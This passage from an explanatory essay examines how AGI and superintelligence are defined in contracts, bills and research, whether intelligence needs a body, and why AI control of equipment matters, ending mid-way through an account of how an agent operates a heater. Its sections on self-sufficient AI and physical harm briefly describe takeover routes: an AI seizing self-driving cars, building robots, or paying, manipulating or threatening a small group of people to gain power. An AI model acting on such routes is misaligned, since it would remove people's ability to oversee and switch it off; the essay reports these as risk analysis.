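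An accountant can check profit, which is its advantage as a measure. The reported test lost much of that advantage because it depended on whether systems were *capable* of generating the money, which requires a forecast. The test makes more sense as a financial arrangement than as a definition of intelligence, because OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the threshold was roughly the point at which they would have received everything OpenAI owed them.

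### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Lawmakers have written more about superintelligence than about AGI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

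*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would count as superintelligence under the bill if it exceeded human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

A summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar, covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognition across "a broad range" of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. This is close to an ordinary definition of AGI, whereas superintelligence usually means something well beyond AGI. The scholars in San Diego who think current models are already AGI could reasonably conclude that the summary covers those models. Changing "a broad range" to "most" and dropping "match" makes the ban considerably narrower but doesn't specify which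 people a system has to beat.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists two, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

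None of these five traits is control of physical equipment, so an AI would not meet any of them just by running a chemical plant. Physical harm is still relevant to the bill, since weapons are on the list and destroying humanity would have physical effects. But a system could help with a weapon by giving people instructions, and the ban would apply however the system caused the harm. A system therefore does not need a robot body to fall under either part of the superintelligence definition.

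The precursor traits may cover more systems than the sponsors intend. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. But in announcing it, the sponsors said today's models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in an opinion piece that the bill would therefore outlaw the leading companies' current models. The magazine has a political reason to oppose the bill, but its argument rests on the sponsors' own description and seems right on this point.

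It is also hard to say how much acceleration counts as "greatly". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Courts might disagree about whether doubling the pace is enough. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

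### Computing power as a legal threshold

The bill's temporary pause on "advanced AI" is based on the amount of computation used in training, not on a description of ability. Stan reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training with a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and by the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

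The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't define AGI. These models show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A chatbot's underlying model can meet that description without matching people at those tasks. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, but the developer can present evidence that its model does not. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a computing threshold, set at 10^26 operations.

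A computing threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to ability. Better training methods can produce a stronger model with fewer operations, and the threshold doesn't distinguish a model that only writes text from one connected to a factory.

S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki, would set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence before it decides how to regulate. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

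### What contracts, laws and research need

Two companies can choose any test for AGI they both accept, as long as they agree on who judges it. They can also avoid the question, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did. They needed to know how long the licence and the payments would last, and calendar dates settled that better than a panel debating what counts as intelligence.

Lawmakers who want to ban a dangerous kind of AI have to define it and can't use a date instead. The definition must be clear enough that developers know beforehand whether they are breaking the law, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague. Definitions based on ability make this difficult because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Definitions based on computing power avoid that problem, but they cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

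Researchers can tolerate more uncertainty because they can revise a flawed test. Hendrycks and colleagues accept disagreement between graders, which is reasonable in a study of AI progress but much less so if a prison sentence depends on the score.

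## Must a general intelligence be able to do physical work?

Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave manual skill out of their definitions of AGI, even though people use their hands at work, at home and in almost everything they learn as children. Some critics doubt that a system without a body could be intelligent at all. Others object only to calling such a system general, which is much easier to defend.

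### What people actually do

Goldfeder and colleagues include walking and fine motor skills, alongside planning and abstract thought, among the abilities that make an ordinary educated person seem general. A definition of general intelligence that covers only cognitive tasks leaves out the physical abilities on that list.

Every definition has to leave something out, though, and nobody expects an AGI to digest food or donate blood. Definitions usually cover only tasks that take intelligence, but these include some physical work. Lifting a sack of cement mostly takes strength, while finding out why a boiler keeps losing pressure takes thought, and a good plumber works out part of the answer by loosening a valve to see what changes.

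The four San Diego scholars who judge current models to be AGI take the opposite side in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). By Johnson's account, they point out that an octopus can control each of its eight arms independently and a person can't, so general intelligence can't require every ability that some creature has. That is true, but it doesn't settle much here, because most people can do the disputed tasks.

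The argument from what people do is therefore an objection to using the word "general" without qualification, and adding a qualifying word would answer it. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes physical AI from digital AI and calls its long-term goal "physical artificial general intelligence".

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Goldfeder and colleagues give the usual explanation that evolution refined the abilities our survival depended on, but not abilities like playing chess.

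Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went further and inferred from the same history that language and reasoning must be fairly simple to add once a creature can cope with the world around it. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move about, while writing is only about five thousand years old. If he is right, a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks leaves out the hardest part of intelligence.

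But a task can be hard for a computer without being a good test of intelligence. Forecasting the weather a month ahead is extremely hard, and we don't call a forecaster stupid for failing at it. Some of the difficulty of physical work may also come from a shortage of data, since the internet holds a vast amount of text but very little about how firmly to grip a ripe tomato. Language models also count against Brooks's ordering, because they became fluent without first learning to move around in the physical world.

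The paradox does support the more modest conclusion that a machine's verbal ability is not reliable evidence of physical ability. In people, we tend to infer one from the other, because a person who can explain how to clear a table can almost always clear one. But language models that do well on written exams have done badly when researchers asked them to run a household robot.

### Symbol grounding

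A more fundamental argument is that a system with no contact with the world can't know what its words mean. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols we can't read. A computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and its output has meaning only for the people who read it.

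Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A system first forms something like a copy of what a horse looks like, which lets it judge how similar two animals are. It then learns which features distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, such as donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Once it has learned enough names this way, it can learn others from words alone. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description.

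That last step greatly reduces the sensing required. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses graph theory, the mathematics of networks, to search dictionaries for a kernel of words from which a reader could learn all the others through definitions. The reader would have to learn the kernel words some other way, but people learn many abstract terms, such as those of mathematics, just by combining words they already know.

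Harnad still denies that ChatGPT understands anything, but in *Language Writ Large* (2024) he admits he is surprised by how much it can do. He suggests that language at such a huge scale has regularities of its own that partly make up for ChatGPT's lack of contact with the world.

Other philosophers doubt that a system needs a body to connect with the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, which a system achieves when its internal states are about things in the world. They think some language models achieve this, especially those fine-tuned on people's ratings of their answers, because such training gives a model the right kind of causal history with the world. On their view, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They don't claim that these models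 understand what they say.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) imagines an AI with no senses or mental images that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers sees no good reason to call this impossible, so he concludes that thinking in general doesn't require senses, although some kinds of thought may. The example is convincing for mathematics, but it is little evidence that an AI without senses could reason about physical equipment such as boilers.

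Researchers can test part of the dispute. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains that if grounding matters, models that have it should represent some concepts measurably differently from models that don't. The evidence so far is mixed. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, language models may struggle to judge how strongly a single word relates to the senses or to movement, as the grounding argument would predict. But in one study, fine-tuning on a sample of human ratings substantially improved their judgments, so the models could improve without bodies of their own by using data from people who have them.

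It is also unclear what a right or wrong answer would prove. An article in The Conversation about the early language model GPT-3 argued that people understand the phrase "paper sandwich wrapper" through what their bodies can do with one, such as scrunching it into a ball. Today's chatbots can easily list such uses. But someone who thinks understanding requires a body will reply that the chatbot is repeating what people with bodies have written, so no list of uses will change their mind.

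### Learning by acting

Brooks tried to build intelligence from sensing and acting. His group's robot Herbert wandered around the offices of MIT's AI laboratory looking for empty drinks cans to carry away. It had no internal map and never stored sensor readings for more than two seconds. Its apparently purposeful behaviour came from about 15 simple routines running together. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), Brooks held that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world just make it more practical.

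Herbert is good evidence that a machine can do something useful without much reasoning, but weak evidence that reasoning has to grow out of such behaviour. In the 1990s Brooks's group began work on a humanoid robot called Cog, which they hoped would learn common sense through experience, but its development had stopped by 2003. Language models, which learn mostly from text rather than from physical experience, got much further with language.

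Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires a loop of sensing and acting, but not a body. An agent that changes a computer program, runs it and reads the error message is acting on something outside itself and learning from the result. They concede that intelligent AI will probably arise in a body first, because a sufficiently rich digital environment is hard to build. They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but deny that intelligence requires physical intuition. This denial follows from their definition of intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Anyone who thinks an intelligent being should know what happens when a full cup is tilted can reject that definition.

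Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice and a ten-year-old can clear a table without special training. If AI is close to human intelligence, he asks, why are there no household robots that can do what the child does, and no cars that learn as quickly as the teenager?

LeCun's explanation is that today's language models lack a good world model, an internal representation that predicts what will happen next and so allows planning. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the physical world is too rich and unpredictable for a system to forecast every pixel, so it must learn a simpler description that keeps what matters. They also think models that produce output one piece at a time are brittle over long tasks because errors accumulate. If each step has an independent 1% chance of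 going wrong, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation underestimates the chance of success for a system that notices and corrects its mistakes, but a robot can't always correct a mistake such as dropping a plate.

Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so LeCun's driving example is now mainly about how machines learn. Developing these taxis took far more driving data than any teenager gets. But the twenty hours a teenager spends learning to drive understate what the skill took to acquire, because the teenager already has about sixteen years of experience seeing and moving, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. LeCun's objection is strong if AGI means learning as efficiently as a person, but weaker if AGI is defined by performance, because then it doesn't matter how slowly a system learned.

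### Measuring the mind and not the motors

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind, and part of their reasoning is clearly right. If engineers move a program from a weak robot to a strong one, the program can lift more but is no smarter, so a test of lifting would partly measure the robot's hardware.

Much of manual skill, however, lies in controlling the hardware. Suppose a person operates a robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show, and folds a shirt. If an AI fails with the same robot and cameras, the hardware can't explain the difference. Researchers who want to measure only the mind can therefore test physical skill, as long as they control for hardware. The newer DeepMind framework includes control of robotic actuators in its list of abilities.

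### The argument from paralysis

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that language models have no body with Voss's example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with others almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Nobody thinks this made him less intelligent. If a person who can't move can still have general intelligence, then general intelligence doesn't require movement.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), a proposal about testing AI, suggests judging how central an ability is partly by how much other abilities decline when it deteriorates. If a person's reasoning gets much worse, so do their mathematics, reading comprehension and planning. Reynolds doesn't apply the idea to movement, but paralysis in adults is close to such an experiment, and it can leave all of those abilities intact, which suggests that movement is less central than reasoning.

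Hawking's case is weaker evidence about how intelligence develops, because he could move normally as a child and became ill only as a young adult. Helen Keller, Voss's other example, could touch, smell and taste, and Chalmers notes that she wasn't born deaf or blind. Children who have never been able to walk or use their hands are better evidence than Hawking, since they can develop normal intelligence, but they still have senses. Chalmers thinks that a human born with no working senses would very probably never learn to think.

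Paralysis also doesn't show that an AI would use a body well if it had one. Hawking's illness stopped him from controlling his muscles, but he presumably still knew how to pick up a cup. A chatbot may lack that knowledge as well as the hands. In the same way, lending a car would help a driver whose own car has broken down, but not someone who never learned to drive.

### Can a body be added later?

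Someone who accepts all this can still say that the mind is the difficult part and that engineers can add a body later. Language models have made this more plausible. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* explains that robot makers had always wanted a practical brain for their machines, and that these models contain so much information about kitchens and recipes that they can answer almost any question that might come up while a robot cooks.

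Harnad rejected an earlier version of this idea in 1990, when many researchers believed that a thinking module "need only be hooked up to peripheral devices" to see the world. He argued that working out which things in the world the module's symbols refer to is most of the problem. Duke University's *Can Intelligence Be Separated From the Body?* reports a similar doubt from Boyuan Chen, who questions the intelligence of robots that engineers train before introducing them to the physical world.

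Current practice lies between these views. *Physical AI* describes robot models that get broad pretraining and then further rounds of training, some of it based on the results of their own actions. Pretraining can therefore be useful, but engineers have to add physical skill as well as hardware. Anyone who calls a system an AGI that merely lacks a body is predicting that this further training will succeed.

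### Three claims about bodies

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that an AI needs a body to develop intelligence, to demonstrate it, or to produce its economic effects. Language models, which learned mostly without bodies, provide different evidence about each claim.

**Developing intelligence.** The University of Sheffield's *AI unlikely to gain human-like cognition, unless connected to real world* describes a research paper that takes this view and proposes robots as the connection. The qualification "human-like" is important. Models with no bodily experience have reached gold-medal standard at academic olympiads, and in a 2025 test judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual people for human. This makes it hard to argue that a system needs its own body to develop wide-ranging mental ability. But these models learned from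 text written by people with bodies, so their results don't show that such ability could arise if nobody had ever touched anything. The results also don't establish whether a machine can develop manual skill without practice.

Whether a system needs a body to demonstrate its intelligence depends on which ability someone claims it has. Harnad distinguishes two forms of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human. The original form requires only conversation, while the extended form also requires the machine to match what people can do in the physical world. Conversation is enough to demonstrate many abilities, such as proving a theorem or writing a working computer program, because the result is correct whether or not the system has a body. But a good description of how to tie a knot doesn't show that a system can tie one, so some people propose physical tests such as making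 coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

**Having economic effects.** Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent trying to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. It could sell code fixes and small software tools, then do more of whatever pays best. A human helper would transfer money and pass identity checks, but the agent would come up with all the ideas. Dingel and Neiman's estimate of how many jobs people can do from home suggests that AI could have very large economic effects without a body. But replacing nearly all human labour would also require machines that can do physical work such as mending roofs, because an AI that tells a roofer what to do hasn't replaced the roofer.

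### Equipment control without a body

An intermediate position requires the AI to control equipment but not to have a body. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes this position in his definition of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. Such an AI surpasses top experts in most fields, works autonomously, and can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment, although it exists only on computers. It makes practical sense to single out equipment control because machines already do much of the world's physical work.

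Requiring a general intelligence to control equipment is consistent with the paralysis argument, because it wouldn't exclude people like Hawking, who spoke by operating a machine through a computer. The requirement also partly answers the worry about grounding. An AI that turns on a heater and then reads a thermometer gets information from the world about the effect of its own action, even though it can't feel the heat.

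Some critics can still object that equipment control leaves out most of what people do with their hands, so it doesn't make a system as general as a person. Others can object that it can make the label depend on circumstances, because the same model might have access to a laboratory at one company and only a chat window at another. A careful definition would require the model to run equipment competently once someone connects it, and to show this in a test on real or realistically simulated machines.

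## Why is control of equipment through a computer singled out?

The definition of "powerful AI" comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated it almost word for word in January 2026. He avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much hype and science fiction. Powerful AI has six properties:

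- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it works more skilfully than the most capable people.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks and ask for clarification when it needs to.
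- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory, it could also design equipment for its own use.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow them down.
- The copies can do unrelated tasks or work together as a team.

Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

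The property about equipment overlaps with the one about remote work. An engineer at home can already use a computer to open a valve or point a telescope, and the definition includes "remote operations" and directing experiments among a remote worker's tasks. Listing equipment separately mainly makes clear that an AI without a body can do more than talk.

The wording also limits the requirement to existing machines, since the AI could design new ones only "in theory". The AI must be able to control robots, but it doesn't need manual skill of its own. If the best available robot is too clumsy to thread a needle, an AI that controls it perfectly but fails to thread the needle could still count as powerful AI.

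### Experiments and faster thinking

Amodei compares adding intelligence to recruiting pilots for an air force, which gains little from them if it has no spare planes. When intelligence is plentiful, he says, the limiting factors include the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. Equipment control helps mainly with speed and data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help them much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

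Amodei describes powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that does everything a biologist does, including running experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. He is answering biologists, who often doubt that AI will transform their field because a program that analyses data can't produce more data or make it better. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies the related problem of how scientists will validate the large number of ideas that AI agents will generate.

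Physical work can take up much of the time in research. Suppose one research cycle, from an idea to a result that suggests the next idea, takes 100 days, with 60 spent on physical steps such as preparing samples and running instruments, and 40 on thinking.

| Change | Physical steps | Thinking | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 60 days | 4 days | 64 days | About 1.6 |
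| Physical steps 3 times faster | 20 days | 40 days | 60 days | About 1.7 |
| Both | 20 days | 4 days | 24 days | About 4.2 |

In general, if *t* is the speed of thinking and *p* the speed of the physical steps, both compared with today:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 ÷ *t* + 0.6 ÷ *p*)

Even if thinking took no time, the 60 days of physical work would remain, so the speed-up would be at most about 1.7 times. Making the physical steps three times faster would give the same speed-up with no improvement in thinking.

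An AI could make laboratory work three times faster without speeding up the instruments, by starting each run as soon as the last one ends. Someone who works 40 hours a week is in the laboratory for less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, and a machine that finishes at six on a Friday evening may sit idle until Monday. Anthropic lists round-the-clock experiments as one use of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared way of connecting AI agents to devices.

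### Processes that can't be hurried

Some physical steps, such as growing cells, can't be sped up. Animal experiments can last months, and studies in people often last years. Suppose that 20 of the 60 physical days in the example are spent waiting for cells to grow. Making the other 40 three times faster cuts the physical steps to about 33 days and the whole cycle to about 37. The overall speed-up is then 2.7 instead of 4.2. Even if everything except the growing took no time, the speed-up couldn't exceed 5.

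This is partly why Amodei predicts that powerful AI would speed up biology about tenfold, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year. Scientists have to repeat experiments a certain number of times, often in sequence, to learn things that nobody could work out by logic.

The example assumes that the number of cycles stays the same, but better thinking could reduce it. A scientist who chooses experiments well might need five cycles where another needs ten, which doubles the speed without any change in the laboratory. Many copies of an AI could also work on separate projects at once. Eventually, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a study in live animals.

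One of Amodei's examples suggests that a lack of ideas, rather than of equipment, sometimes holds science back. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but about 25 years passed before anyone realized that it could be used to edit genes. The scientific case for equipment control is therefore strongest in fields where researchers already have more good ideas than they can test.

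### How much work is physical?

The economic argument is that much paid work is physical, and an AI confined to a screen can't do it. *Agents, robots, and us*, a November 2025 report from the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that activities requiring physical ability take up about 35% of working hours in the United States. These activities fill more than half the working day for about 40% of workers, including drivers, cooks, builders and healthcare aides.

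The research group Epoch AI used a language model to sort the tasks in a large American database of occupations, and found that people could do only about 34% of them remotely. The rest includes both physical work and plenty of non-physical work that has to be done in person, such as calming a noisy class. Very roughly, a third of American work is physical, a third is non-physical but done in person, and a third could be done remotely. The split is approximate because it combines McKinsey Global Institute's count of hours with Epoch AI's count of tasks. For the physical share alone, McKinsey's 35% of hours is the better estimate, though the share is probably higher in countries with more farming and manufacturing.

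Equipment control covers only part of that 35%. McKinsey Global Institute estimated that machines demonstrated by late 2025 could in theory do physical work amounting to 13% of all working hours, mostly in jobs such as driving and operating machinery. The other 22% needed people, largely because it takes dexterity and awareness of one's surroundings. Equipment control alone would probably cover less than 13%, because some of those machines also have some manual skill.

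Working hours understate the importance of equipment, however, because they count only the work people still do. A small staff can run a power station that supplies a whole city. An AI that took over the station's control room would replace few workers, but it would be running the electricity supply that most other work depends on.

### Would physical work hold the economy back?

Epoch AI argues that work that can't be done remotely probably wouldn't hold back an economy in which AI did all the remote work. Much depends on how easily remote work can replace other work, as when a doctor sees a patient by video. During the pandemic, about a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet national output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that substitution is fairly easy.

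The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who switched to working from home were mostly those whose jobs allowed it, and they relied on others who kept stocking shops and driving lorries. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar explanation, that many people could always have worked remotely but went to the office for a small gain in productivity.

The pessimistic version of the estimate assumes that substitution is hard. Let *r* be the amount of remote work done and *n* the amount of all other work, each as a multiple of today's level. The standard economic formula that Epoch AI uses then comes down to this:

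Output = 1 ÷ (0.34 ÷ *r* + 0.66 ÷ *n*)

It has the same form as the formula for the research cycle. Epoch AI assumes that half of the remote workers displaced by AI would move into other jobs. Out of every 100 units of work, that raises the non-remote part from 66 to 83, so *n* is about 1.26. If AI multiplies remote work by 100, output reaches about 1.9 times today's level. Multiplying remote work by 1,000 still gives about 1.9, because non-remote work limits output. If AI-run machines also tripled non-remote work, output would reach about 5.6 times today's level.

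In the optimistic version, which Epoch AI considers more likely, substitution is easy and output grows more than tenfold with no progress in robotics. In that case, an AI doesn't need to control equipment to have a very large economic effect. Equipment control matters most if substitution is hard.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that people would probably keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". By January 2026 he was less sure that physical jobs were safe. He pointed out that machines already do much of the physical work in manufacturing, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them. He thought physical jobs might still protect workers for a while, but worried that it wouldn't be long.

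### Directing people instead of machines

An AI could get a great deal of physical work done by telling people what to do, without controlling any equipment itself. Even the virtual biologist could work this way, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI-directed human labour would come before fully automated factories because it only requires AI to get better at thinking. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI could also redesign a whole factory's process, or coordinate thousands of people on one project.

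They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice might double what the average worker produces, better management might triple what a firm gets from its workers, and the number of manual workers might double as AI takes over office jobs. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round to "about 10X".

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and their tenfold estimate seems optimistic. The best firms do better partly because they have better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar account for this only roughly, by reducing the improvement they assume for firms. They also assume that a great many former office workers would take up manual jobs and do them well.

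Still, the objection is a good one, because if an AI could double or triple physical output by giving instructions, someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy shouldn't wait for it to control equipment. But unlike machines, people sleep, can do only one thing at a time, and may refuse. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces, but he doubts that they would put up with it and hopes they wouldn't.

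### Could AI keep itself running?

As long as AI depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips, people can withhold that work. An AI that controlled the equipment would need fewer people.

Hendrycks and colleagues define "self-sustaining AI" as an AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. An AI might meet that definition by earning money online, renting computers and paying human technicians to maintain them.

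In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a much harder condition. She asks whether the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. At first they would only have to maintain what they had by repairing the power supply, chips and buildings. They could run some extra copies by using the same hardware more efficiently. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants.

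Cotra counts the whole population of AI systems together with its machines, so the test depends on what people have built and connected as well as on how capable the models are. An AI that could run every power station in the world wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still ran them all. She sees this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate these industries as soon as they can.

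An AI that could control equipment through a computer would still need people for some physical work. It could manage a power grid from the control room, but someone would have to replace a damaged cable. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could do such jobs. Lee expects companies to use specialized machines for 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining tasks are also scattered around the world, so a factory that needs a material from a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine.

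Lee also argues that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. The workers know which settings each machine needs, and much of that isn't written down. Cotra answers that companies will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

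Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. They disagree partly about whether robots are limited mainly by poor control, as Cotra suspects, or also by hands that are too crude and bodies that break down too often.

The number of people AI needs could matter long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take power would have to persuade, pay or threaten only a small group. Independence from people is therefore a good reason to track whether AI can control equipment, but complete independence also requires manual skill, or a radically different technology that does the same job.

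### The industrial explosion

Once machines can do every step of making more machines, physical production could grow the way a population does. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. After the stage in which AI directs human workers, they expect fully autonomous factories whose robots build more robots and factories. A large collection of different machines could copy itself as a group, so no single robot would have to copy itself. In a third stage, extremely small machines would build things at the scale of atoms.

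They expect this to start later and go more slowly than a rapid improvement in AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but building millions of units of a new robot would take years.

The world's robot population last took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that autonomous factories could double the population in about a year if AI labour were abundant, even with today's physical technology. Experience would make robots cheaper to build, so later doublings would take less time. Based on other industries, they think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

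That range makes a large difference to how fast the number of robots grows. If each doubling takes a year at first and the pace doubles after every three doublings, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half. Reaching 64 times would take just under two years if the pace doubled after every doubling, and five and a half years if it doubled after every five.

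Moorhouse (2026) interviewed the physicist Damon Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Binder used another method to reach a similar starting figure, a doubling time of roughly a year. He estimated how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible, but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

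The same caution applies to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. They guess that shortages of raw materials won't stop the growth, but say this needs more research. The loop also has to be nearly complete. If robots did 99% of the work of building a factory and people did the last 1%, the supply of people would soon limit the number of factories. Controlling existing machines could start the process, but production couldn't keep doubling without machines that can do the remaining work.

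### Physical harm

Control of equipment is also singled out for safety reasons. A person can notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but a wrong command to a pump takes effect at once and may be impossible to undo. Harm can also come from a person who misuses the system, or from an AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

Amodei thinks the best counterargument to the fear that an AI could take over the world is that it has no body, but he doesn't find this convincing. An AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or speed up robot development and build a fleet of robots. It could also pay people to act for it or manipulate them into doing so.

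He also worries about human misuse of equipment. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Gubrud made a similar point in 1997 when he listed resistance to orders among the limits on human armies. A general who needs ten thousand soldiers has to persuade them to fight, and some may refuse.

Safety concerns justify monitoring which machines an AI can reach more than they justify including equipment control in a definition of AGI. An AI that runs a furnace badly may be more dangerous than one that runs it well, but only the second would pass a test of ability. An AI with no access to a furnace can't damage it directly, however capable it is. A safety inspector would want to know what the AI is connected to, what limits the machines enforce and whether someone can switch them off. Anthropic plans to develop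 safety evaluations with its partners before it releases its hardware standard openly.

### Equipment that software can't reach

All these arguments assume that the AI can send commands to the machines, and often it can't. Anthropic's standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, so it excludes a hand-turned valve or an old oven with a dial. Devices with such an interface may still be hard to use together. According to iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic Lets AI Agents Run Lab Robots With a New Hardware Standard* (2026), laboratories typically spend weeks or months connecting their hardware because most devices don't communicate with each other.

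Owners can often get around this by fitting a motor to the valve or pointing a camera at the dial. Whether they do depends on the cost. A drug company may be willing to pay to automate a laboratory that runs thousands of similar experiments a week, while a small bakery has little reason to replace an oven that works.

As owners connect more machines, the same AI model can do more in the physical world without becoming any more capable. The number of machines it can operate therefore depends as much on the equipment as on the model. A very capable AI might write the software to connect a device that is hard to connect, or design a replacement with a proper interface, but someone would still have to build and install the replacement.

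## How does an AI model run laboratory and factory equipment?

An AI model controls a machine by exchanging messages with other software. The model writes a text request, which a chain of programs and electronics turns into movement, heat or light.

Suppose a scientist asks an AI agent to warm a sample to 37°C. One command travels from the model to the heater and back in seven steps:

1. The goal. The scientist types the request, along with any limits, such as a deadline.
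2. The device description. The agent reads that the heater can report its temperature and accept a target between 20°C and 60°C.
3. The tool call. The model outputs a request to set the target to 37°C. The harness recognizes this as a command rather than part of a reply, and passes it on.
4. The driver. A driver is software that translates general commands into the signals a particular device accepts. It checks that 37°C is within the permitted range and sends the command.
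5. The physical action. Current flows through the heating element and the sample warms up.
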